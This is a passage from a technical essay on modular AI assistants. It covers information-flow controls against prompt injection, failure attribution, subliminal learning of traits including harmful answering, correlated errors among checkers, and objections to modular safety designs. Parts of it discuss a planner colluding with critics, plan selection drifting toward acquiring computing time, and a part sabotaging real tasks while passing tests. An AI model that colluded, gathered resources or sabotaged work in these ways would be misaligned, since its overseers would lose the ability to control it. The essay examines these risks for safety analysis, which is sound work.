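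3. A registered program transforms the data and gives the result a less restrictive label, for example by removing the names of participants.
4. The agent reads the restricted data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the context and returns only an answer in a fixed form, so the main context keeps its old label.

The first route doesn't help with the message to the co-author, because no completed step makes her a permitted reader. The fourth route would have worked only if the assistant had chosen it before the core read the notes. The remaining options are approval for this one message or a program that removes everything private from the result.

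APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out the label that the context would have afterwards. If it checked only the current label, a tool that reads and sends in one operation could read a confidential file and send it out. After the call, APPA checks the data that actually came back before adding it to the context.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes. APPA completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2 percent. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test. The developers tested their system under policies they wrote themselves.

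The recovery routes are deliberate exceptions to the isolation, so the system is only as safe as the operations on the list. A branch that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still give the wrong answer. A program that removes names may leave enough details to identify someone. APPA records each exception so the company can later find out why a message left the system, but it can't check whether the exception was a good idea.

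### What may pass between the assistant's parts

The company can now write down what each pair of parts in the research assistant may exchange. The messages can take the form used in SPA, whose planner receives only descriptions of stored results, such as "statistical results from an influenza paper". Their content enters the plan only while it is running. With labels on, SPA still retrieved the right result in 89.9 percent of the cases where a later request could reuse one, so a planner can often work without reading the memory store.

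*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that lets a checked value from an untrusted text fill one particular field of an action. A file path from an error log may fill the file path field, but it can't determine which tool is used or whether approval has been given. In 400 tests with coding agents, the system let no unauthorized action through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In the research assistant, a web address from the influenza paper could fill the address field of a fetch request if the address is on the permitted list.

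In the table, all messages between separate programs go through the scheduler, which checks their labels. The code and virology modules have no direct connection to the planner, the memory store or the tool runner, because all their inputs and outputs go through the language core.

| Parts | What may pass | In what form | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and language core | Steps to the core; progress reports back | Steps based only on the user's request; one of eight fixed reports | Up to 3 bits per report; a false report can mislead the planner |
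| Planner and tool runner | Requests to fetch a page or run a script | A form with a separate check for each field | Outside sites can observe which pages the assistant fetches and when |
| Planner and memory store | Descriptions of stored items, but not their content | Type, date and a subject from a fixed list | The descriptions reveal what the user is working on |
| Language core and memory store | Relevant notes to the core; the finished summary to the store | Text with its label | All the notes that the core receives; a false summary can mislead later work, though it stays marked as untrusted |
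| Language core and tool runner | Pages and results to the core; scripts to the sandbox | Text marked as untrusted; scripts only after a check and with the network off | A page can distort the summary or the script; a script written after the core has read the notes may contain parts of them |
| Memory store and tool runner | Nothing | None | Timing, if they share a processor |
| Language core and code module | Everything the core is processing | Shared hidden state | Everything in the context |
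| Language core and virology module | The same for cleared users; nothing if the module is unloaded | Shared hidden state | Everything in the context while the module is loaded |
| Code module and virology module | Everything, if both are loaded | Shared hidden state | Whatever either module computes |

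## Testing and debugging parts and the whole

The rules for what may pass between the research assistant's parts also make the parts easier to test. They specify what the tool runner can receive and return, so its team can test it alone with a prepared list of requests. If the team records the inputs and the random seed, it can repeat a failed run exactly. If the assistant starts failing just after the team replaces the tool runner, the team can check the new tool runner first.

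Tests of the separate parts are weak evidence about the whole assistant unless the specification is complete and the parts fail independently. A specification is complete if a part that passes its tests does everything the other parts rely on. It is easy to leave a gap. For example, the tool runner may return infection rates as percentages while the script that analyzes them expects fractions. Both pass their own tests because neither specification mentions units, but the rates in the summary are a hundred times too high.

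### Ten parts, 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations

Suppose a task needs ten parts, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

so about one task in ten fails. For the whole to succeed 99 percent of the time, each part would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

Whether the parts fail independently has a limited effect on this calculation. If each of the ten parts fails on 1 percent of tasks, the whole succeeds 90 percent of the time when no two parts fail on the same task, and 99 percent of the time when all ten fail on exactly the same tasks. Shared failures help when a task needs every part, because they affect fewer tasks, but they do harm when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

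High reliability also takes many test runs to demonstrate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a part fails at most 1 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. To show that it fails at most 0.1 percent of the time, the tester needs 2,995 such runs.

Ten parts form 45 pairs. If an operator can switch each part on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each of them 299 times takes over 300,000 runs. Replacing one part affects the 512 combinations that include it. Morrison and colleagues found that replacing the code expert in BAR hardly changed the model's scores in other domains, but BAR has only five experts.

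A tester concerned only with pairs needs only six combinations of the ten parts. Each part is on in a different three of the first five combinations. There are ten ways to choose three from five, one for each part. Any two of these choices overlap, so every pair runs together at least once, and because the choices differ, each part also runs without the other. In the sixth combination, every part is off. The six profiles that Roland and colleagues compared for GRAM (no module, each module alone, and all four) also cover every pair. But testing only pairs can miss a fault that needs three parts, such as a leak from the memory store through the language core to the tool runner.

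### Assume-guarantee reasoning

For conventional programs, engineers can sometimes replace testing with proof. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove each part correct on the assumption that the other parts keep certain promises, then prove that the other parts do keep them. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ for "part *M* guarantees *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy *A*". The basic rule is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle G \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}$$

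The engineers prove the two statements above the line. The statement below it follows from them and means that *M*₁ and *M*₂ running together guarantee *G* without further assumptions.

In the research assistant, *M*₁ could be the tool runner and *M*₂ the scheduler's fixed program. *A* is the condition that every request names an address on the permitted list, and *G* is the guarantee that no data go to any other address. The engineers never have to analyze the two programs as one system. This saves a lot of work because two programs with 1,000 possible states each can have a million combined states.

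The rule needs more care when each part relies on the other. "The memory store is correct if the language core is" and "the language core is correct if the memory store is" can both be true when neither part is correct. A valid proof has to show that both parts behave correctly at the start, and that each behaves correctly at the next step if the other has behaved correctly so far.

Learned parts rarely have a specification precise enough for such proofs. The company wants the language core to guarantee that a summary is faithful to the paper, but nobody can write "faithful" as a formula or list the texts on which the core works well. The company can specify that the summary has at most 500 words and carries the right label, and a conventional program can enforce both. Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore suits permissions, formats and labels better than the quality of the core's output.

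A measured success rate is a weaker guarantee, because it depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the code module handles 99.5 percent of common requests correctly but only 70 percent of unusual ones. If unusual requests make up 2 percent of the total, its overall success rate is 98.9 percent. If a new planner raises their share to 20 percent, the rate falls to 93.6 percent, even though the code module hasn't changed.

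### Finding the part that failed

Even small systems of learned parts can be hard to debug. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that wrote captions for photographs. One part detected words that fitted the image, another composed sentences from them, and a third chose the best sentence. The researchers had people correct one part's output, ran the rest of the program on the corrected version and measured how much the captions improved. They found that errors could grow or disappear in later parts, and that correcting one part could even make the final caption worse.

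Systems of language-model agents are larger, and their parts communicate in ordinary language. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the fault by reading the log of a failed task. The test, Who&When, has 184 logs from 127 agent systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems. The other was built by hand and supplied 58 of the logs, which are much longer than the others.

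Each log has a label for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with step *t* corrected. The decisive step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Three experts determined this by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

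The language model GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases when it received the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it received the log one step at a time, but it succeeded in only 14.2 percent of cases, compared with about 11.6 percent for a random choice. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero with every method.

Results had improved considerably by October 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Who&When. The GPT-4o rows are for tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

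| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
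| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step where a failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier outputs that contributed to it. It then goes forward through these steps and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also searches separately for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed attempt. A language model then picks, from at most four candidates, the step whose repair would most likely have saved the run. Removing the loop search lowered accuracy at identifying the step from 50 to 33.3 percent on the generated systems. On the hand-built system, EMFA beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, a difference of only two logs.

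The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages fit test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so these samples are also small. On the hand-built system, the leading models scored between 25 and 39.3 percent at naming the step, while no small model scored above 10.7 percent with the same kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues say the leading models do only modestly better than small ones on this system, but that is true only for naming the agent.

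Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model as it processed the logs. On the generated systems, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 percent of cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 percent. They conclude that the model's hidden states contain information that its answers don't reflect. But they trained the classifier on labeled logs from the same benchmark, so it may also have learned where these particular systems tend to fail.

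### What a log can establish

Faults are easier to locate when the log includes what each part received as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When records only what each agent wrote. They estimate that in at least 21 percent of its cases, developers can't reliably find the fault from outputs alone. Their own benchmark has 220 failures with complete records, including each part's inputs, instructions and tools. Using these records, an agent that searched the log named the right part in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54 and 17 percent. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy for the step only to 33.3 percent.

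In the research assistant, the scheduler can record every message between process-level modules, but it has no such record for the code and virology modules because they exchange no messages. A complete log would contain the user's private notes, so it needs the same access rules as the notes. It would also contain any planted sentences from web pages, so a model that reads it should have no power to change the assistant.

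Even a complete log may not settle which part was at fault. If the language core misreads the number of pupils in the influenza study and a checking program misses the mistake, the core made the decisive error by Who&When's definition. Chen and colleagues instead blame the checking program if its job was to catch such mistakes, because the run could still have succeeded until the program missed this one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid explanations, and that a method should report all the plausible ones. This is sensible for the company, which might repair the core, the checking program or both.

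*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to look for the earliest failure that the log can support, and warns against blaming the last visible error. An answer a few steps off is often good enough for this purpose. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted answers within five steps of the right one, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built system rose to 43.1 percent. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that many of a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions on the hand-built system were more than 30 steps off.

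Modularity still helps with repairs, because a developer who knows which part is faulty can replace it without knowing the exact step that failed. But the methods identify the right part in about two-thirds of cases, so about one repair in three would start with the wrong part. The methods are more reliable across many failures. In Who&When's hand-built system, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a company could use them to decide which part to improve first.

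### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Several parts can also acquire the same fault in training, and testing one part against another may then not reveal it. One way this can happen is subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through training data that seem unrelated to the trait.

Their best-known experiment works as follows:

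1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student, a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

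A small version of GPT-4.1 named owls in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. Students also picked up a teacher's tendency to give harmful answers, even though their training data was again filtered numbers.

The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0, shows why. Its answer to number questions is *a* + *b*, and its owl score is *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *b* to 1, which also changes its answer to number questions to 1. The student then learns only to answer number questions with 1. This raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's owl score rises to 0.5 although its data never mentioned owls. In a student with a different base, the answer to number questions might be *a* − *b*. The same training would then lower its owl score to −0.5.

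Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect in a real language model. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favorite animal are simplistic, and that it's unclear how more complex traits might pass to a student.

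### The dispute about adapters

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect depends on how developers train the student. In the open-weight models tested, training an adapter produced the effect, but fine-tuning all the weights did not. The effect was also weak when the adapter's rank was very low or very high. Love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64.

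The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. One student learned from a teacher that loved wolves. When Nief and colleagues tested it with the same system prompt as in training, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers. Without a system prompt, the figure was at most 13.1 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. The training prompt had introduced the model as "Qwen", and switching off the adapter at that name alone removed most of the effect.

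Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. Their evidence supports this well for the open-weight models they tested. However, the strongest and most consistent results had come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Even if the effect is an artifact of adapters, it is still a concern for modular systems, because many weight-level modules are adapters on a shared base model. An assistant also usually has the same system prompt in training and in use, and developers often train on answers written by a related model, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues did with their soft prompts. A modular system can therefore combine all the conditions under which the effect appeared.

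Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found in October that the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's. For each of 30 traits in a category, such as colors or animals, they trained a student on the outputs of a teacher with that trait. They then measured how much the training had changed the probability of all 30 possible answers:

$$SL(z, z') = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

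Here *z* is the teacher's trait and *z*′ is the student's possible answer. A teacher that loved emerald could shift the student toward "green" more than toward "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, that trait came from the same group, such as similar colors. The pattern appeared in several model families, and with arithmetic solutions and Python code as well as numbers.

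These results don't settle the dispute about adapters, because every student was a rank-8 adapter on the teacher's own base model. The measure is also very sensitive, since an answer can become many times more probable and still be unlikely. But the results matter for testing, because if the code module learned from the outputs of a model with a known flaw, a tester who looks only for that flaw may miss a related one.

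### Models that make the same mistakes

Parts can share faults without any hidden transmission. The code module and the planner may have inherited the same error from their base model, or two unrelated models may have learned it from the same web pages. Some questions are also hard enough that many models get them wrong.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on each. Most versions were very reliable, but more than one version failed in 1,255 of the tests, far more than would be expected if the versions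 failed independently.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

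*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to favor models similar to itself. Both studies used models that are now old, and more capable models may share different mistakes, but there is no good reason to assume their errors are independent.

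### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose the company adds two checkers for the scripts that the code module writes, and each misses 10 percent of faulty scripts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If they fail on the same scripts, both miss 10 percent, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, let *p* be the share that each misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Both then miss

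$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.1 and a fairly weak correlation of *ρ* = 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7 percent. Out of 10,000 faulty scripts, 370 would pass both checkers, almost four times the 100 that would pass if the checkers' misses were independent.

Adding more checkers may not help if they share a base model. Suppose 5 percent of faults are invisible to every checker built on that model, and the checkers miss the remaining faults independently. If each checker misses 10 percent of all faults, two together miss about 5.3 percent and three miss about 5.01 percent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 5 percent.

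The company can estimate the correlation by planting known faults. If it plants 1,000 faults and each of the two checkers misses 100, both should miss about 10 of the same faults if their misses are independent. If both miss 37, the correlation is about 0.3. This estimate may not hold for the faults the code module actually produces, because those may be harder to find than the ones people think of planting.

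### What separation would fix

The research assistant's teams could reduce shared faults by using different training data, base models or staff, but each measure addresses only some of the causes.

| What is separate | Faults it should make less common | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Errors and planted documents in one team's data | Errors in the shared base model |
| Base model | Errors inherited from one set of weights; most subliminal learning | Errors common across the web; questions that are hard for every model |
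| Team | One group's misreadings, bad labels and programming mistakes | Gaps in the shared specification; mistakes that different people tend to make |

Separate datasets help little if they come from the same source. Two teams may collect different biology papers that repeat the same mistaken result, or train on answers from the same language model. A student model can learn an error stated in another model's answers even if the two have different base models, since a shared base is needed only for hidden traits to transfer.

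Using separate teams doesn't correct flaws in a specification they all follow. If the specification omits units, two teams may both assume percentages. Having each team write its own tests may expose the omission, but only if someone compares the tests.

Weight-level modules all have to fit the same base model, so a checker with a different base model has to run as a process-level module.

The company can also use checks that don't depend on a language model. For the influenza paper, a conventional program can test whether the numbers of pupils in each school add up to the reported total, or run the script on invented data with a known correct result. Such checks can catch a mistake that every available model makes, but only where somebody can state exactly what conditions the right answer must satisfy.

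## The safety argument for modular systems and its objections

Using different data, base models and teams makes it less likely that the research assistant's parts fail in the same way. Some advocates of modular design expect much more from it. They argue that it would give people the benefits of an AGI without a single powerful agent that might pursue aims of its own. Drexler made the fullest case in 2019, and he revised it in 2023. A proposal from online discussions of AI safety adds that each part should run as a stateless service, which keeps nothing from one task to the next. Taken together, the argument has four premises:

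1. Limited parts can add up to general competence.
2. The parts stay limited.
3. The whole system has no aims that its parts lack.
4. The cost of keeping the parts separate is bearable.

The sources don't list the premises in this form, but the conclusion depends on all four. If the first is false, the system isn't general. If the second is false, one of the parts may be the dangerous agent, and if the third is false, the system as a whole may be. If the fourth is false, somebody else will build an undivided system that outcompetes the modular one.

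### Premise 1: limited parts can add up to general competence

Drexler starts from how companies develop AI and argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can also automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. A collection of AI services could then build a new service whenever a user needs an ability the existing ones lack. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) equates general intelligence with this automated development of services. Suppose a user asks the research assistant to analyse whale song. None of its parts can do this, so a development service collects recordings, trains a classifier, tests it and adds it to the system. Each part is narrow, but the system is general because it can keep adding parts.

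The difficult step is development, because something has to understand the request, choose an approach and judge the result. Drexler divides this work into further services, such as interpreting requests, suggesting implementations and assessing feedback. But interpreting any request a person might make is a very broad ability, so dividing the work doesn't guarantee that every part is narrow.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. They also argue that economics favours such systems, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses buy cheaper specialists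 instead. Software that directs each task to the right specialist then becomes more valuable.

This supports the first premise but not the safety argument as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues treat the patchwork as a danger because it could form without anyone planning it or noticing that it had become generally capable. They would watch for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They are less worried about systems designed to be modular, since developers can build in safeguards from the start.

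The main evidence against the premise is that the leading systems of 2026 are general models with software around them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, works in several fields, so OpenAI didn't need a separate model for each. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report, lists its scores as 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 64.6 percent on a test of scientific work and 57.9 percent on a test that includes software development.

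The same model also took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses.

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
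|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chose to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its internal reasoning state, with older conversation condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the surrounding software accounted for the difference of 37 percentage points. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

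Neither harness adds a specialist or divides the work, though an advocate of modular systems might conclude from the result that the arrangement around a model matters as much as the model. The adapter helps one general model remember what it has already worked out, so if anything the result is evidence for keeping information together. It doesn't show that narrow parts would have failed, because ARC Prize compared harnesses rather than a general model with a group of narrow ones. It also doesn't show that Astra is an AGI. ASCII reports ARC Prize's caution that the test uses closed environments and that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

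Drexler's services model looks weaker as a prediction than it did in 2019, because one network now provides many of the services he expected separate systems to provide. It is still a possible design. BAR's separately trained experts nearly matched a jointly retrained model, although they all depended on a base model that was already a general assistant.

### Premise 2: the parts stay limited

In his 2015 post *Intelligence modules*, Stuart Armstrong reported the modular plan and objected that a module might contain much more than its job seems to require. For example, a natural-language parser, which works out the structure of a sentence, could be a general intelligence motivated to understand language.

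This is a real possibility, because understanding language takes knowledge of the world. In "The nurse vaccinated the girl because she was at risk", a parser has to identify whom "she" refers to. Grammar allows either person, and only knowledge of why people get vaccinated makes the girl the more likely answer. The more such sentences a parser has to get right, the more knowledge it needs of medicine, law, machines and people's motives. Training for accuracy therefore pushes a parser towards general knowledge, even if its developers want a narrow tool.

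Armstrong presented a list of remedies as the beginning of a method. Some assume that an opaque AI designs its successor as a set of modules. The table applies the remedies to a module that is a trained language model.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make the module as short as possible | Leaves no room for unnecessary abilities | One general method can be shorter than thousands of special rules |
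| Start with a modular AI and track its modules as it becomes more intelligent | Reveals when a module gains new abilities | Testers find only the abilities they test for |
| Have the AI write a longer, clearer version of the module with no added functions | Lets people inspect it | Somebody must check that the two versions do the same thing |
| Compare the complexity of the module's behaviour with that of its task | Exposes abilities that the task doesn't need | Parsing any sentence correctly is itself an extremely complex task |
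| Change the module's data and introduce bugs | Stops modules from working only with each other | Makes a module robust, which may favour general abilities |
| Require that turning the module to another use would take many changes | Keeps a parser far from being a planner | A new prompt can turn a language model from parsing to planning without changing any weights |
| Require that the module fail in a very different world, but not when the same facts are presented differently | A general learner would adapt where a narrow module fails | A general module could fail on purpose, and an AGI's parts may need to adapt |
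| Prevent overfitting, and accept good average accuracy instead of perfection | Reduces the pressure to learn everything | Errors add up when a task needs many parts |
| Require that the module would work with other AIs' modules but be of no use to an AI with opposite aims | Removes anything that another AI could take over as a starting point | Nobody can list all the uses that a capable opponent might find |
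| Have the designing AI work as if nobody will ever build the module | Removes its reason to hide anything inside | Requires an AI that reliably acts on an assumption it may know to be false |
| Limit how much the designing AI tries to achieve or change | Makes it less likely to build general abilities into a module | Developers must already know how to limit an AI's aims |

Two of these remedies would work as tests. In the first, a tester describes an invented language in the module's context and asks the module to parse a sentence in that language. In the second, the tester replaces the parsing instructions with a request for a plan. A narrow English parser would fail both tests, but the research assistant's language core would probably pass them, which would show that it is a general system used as a parser.

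Removing knowledge of one subject is easier than removing a general ability. GRAM largely removed knowledge of virology, but the ability to plan or deceive is not learned from a separate set of texts, and a developer who removed planning from the language core would probably also make the core worse at writing code.

Developers can also limit a part by restricting its role rather than its ability. In 2019, Drexler gave the example of a translation system, which may need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but whose task is still to turn one text into another and then stop. His *The Open Agency Model* (2023) went further and allowed very capable models in any role. In its design, AI critics help people choose between proposed plans, and the systems that carry out the chosen plan work step by step, within a budget and a schedule. *Role Architectures* makes a similar case for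 giving each system designated inputs and a fixed set of possible actions. Developers then have to ensure acceptable behavior only in particular roles, which is much easier than ensuring it in every situation a public chatbot might meet.

How much a role limits a system depends on what the system may produce. A chess program that chooses among about 30 legal moves can send log₂ 30, or roughly 5, bits per move, and it can do nothing except choose a move. A planner produces instructions that other systems carry out, so it can produce a harmful plan while staying within its role. The role still keeps the planner from acting alone, but people must then rely on the critics to recognize a bad plan.

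One objection to the services model is that parts too limited to be dangerous may not add up to general intelligence. If they do, it may be because one part, most likely the planner, is already generally intelligent, and controlling that part is as hard as controlling a single AGI. Drexler's later model allows for such a planner. To keep it manageable, the system discards most of its proposals and has several independent critics examine the rest.

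The critics could fail by colluding with the planner, though Drexler argues that collusion between highly intelligent systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. The critics can also fail without colluding, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The premise is therefore more plausible for roles than for abilities, and for roles it depends on isolation, the scheduler and how different the critics are.

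### Premise 3: the whole has no aims that its parts lack

A company can pursue a policy that none of its employees would choose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of AI agents may likewise have motives distinct from those of its members. If so, a developer could test every part of the research assistant, find no dangerous aim and still build a system that behaves as if it had one.

A comment on Drexler's 2023 post gives a more specific version of the objection. Even if every agent in an open agency behaves well, the process that selects plans may favour those that obtain a larger budget. Suppose the company saves every successful plan and gives the planner a random sample of them as examples, and that the planner's new plans resemble the sample. Plans that request extra computing time succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others 50 percent. If *p*ₜ is the share of plans with such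 a request in round *t*, the share in the next round is

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.6\,p_t}{0.6\,p_t + 0.5\,(1-p_t)}$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of plans that request extra time to plans that don't by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If 1 percent of plans request extra time at first, about 49 percent do after 25 rounds and 99 percent after 50. The planner only imitates examples, the scheduler only applies its rules, and the library only stores what worked, but the assistant as a whole acquires more and more computing time, as a system with that goal would.

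A tendency like this is far from a scheme to seize power, and the scheduler can stop it with a fixed limit. But a limit works only for a resource that somebody has thought of. If the scheduler caps computing time, the same selection could still favour plans that include requests for wider file access, or summaries that please users by leaving out bad news.

Drexler accepts part of this. He argues that systems built for bounded tasks need not seek resources or protect themselves, however intelligent they are, and that a system of agents need not behave like a single agent with one goal. But he also says that societies and organizations may be drawn towards such goals, and he calls for further study of what conditions keep a collection of services from becoming agent-like.

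The stateless-service proposal tries to close the gap by keeping tasks short and erasing memory between them. Each network's weights stay fixed while it is in use. After each task, the system erases all intermediate results so that the next task starts from the same state. A bricklaying robot, for instance, would lose its working memory after finishing each wall. A conventional program removes information that the task doesn't require, such as the date, and rejects inputs unlike those in the network's training data.

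Erasing memory also helps with testing. Suppose the company hides one real task among 1,000 test tasks, and the part can't tell them apart. If the part sabotages 1 percent of tasks at random, the chance that it sabotages at least one test is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. If it sabotages 0.1 percent of tasks, the chance is 63 percent. The calculation assumes the testers recognize sabotage when it happens, and that nothing in the real task, such as an unusually detailed file, reveals that it is real.

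These measures make it harder for a part to carry a plan of its own from one task to the next, but the system as a whole still has memory. In the example with computing time, every part could be stateless, because all the memory is in the library of past plans. The company could empty the library, but the assistant would then no longer learn from experience. The user's notes, the programs the assistant has written and any web page it has changed also outlast the task, and each can influence the next task.

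A more basic objection to the proposal is that its guarantee depends on knowing in advance what to forbid. The guarantee holds when the possible actions are few enough for a program to describe the unacceptable ones, and when the list of threats is complete. Nobody can write such a description for an AGI, and if somebody could, the system would effectively be narrow. Defenders of stateless services reply that even a general model can have a narrow channel. A language model connected only to a text terminal, for example, can only display text. But a person who reads the text can act on it, and no rule about terminals covers what that person does.

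Self-driving cars show what a complete description looks like when one is possible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defined a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

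Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*_min or more, while the front car brakes at *b*_max or less. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, *ρ* is half a second, and *a*, *b*_min and *b*_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. A small program can check this rule regardless of what the driving network outputs.

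Even so, the rule mainly keeps the car from being at fault in an accident. It can't prevent every collision, for instance if the car in front hits a wall and stops abruptly. Such a rule is possible because the danger depends on a few measurable quantities, whereas a request to help a scientist with her research has no equivalent of a safe distance.

### Premise 4: the cost is bearable

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents sharing a task, giving each arrangement the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. In one arrangement the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the others they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the range of relative changes across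 the four arrangements.

| Type of task | Single agent | Change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
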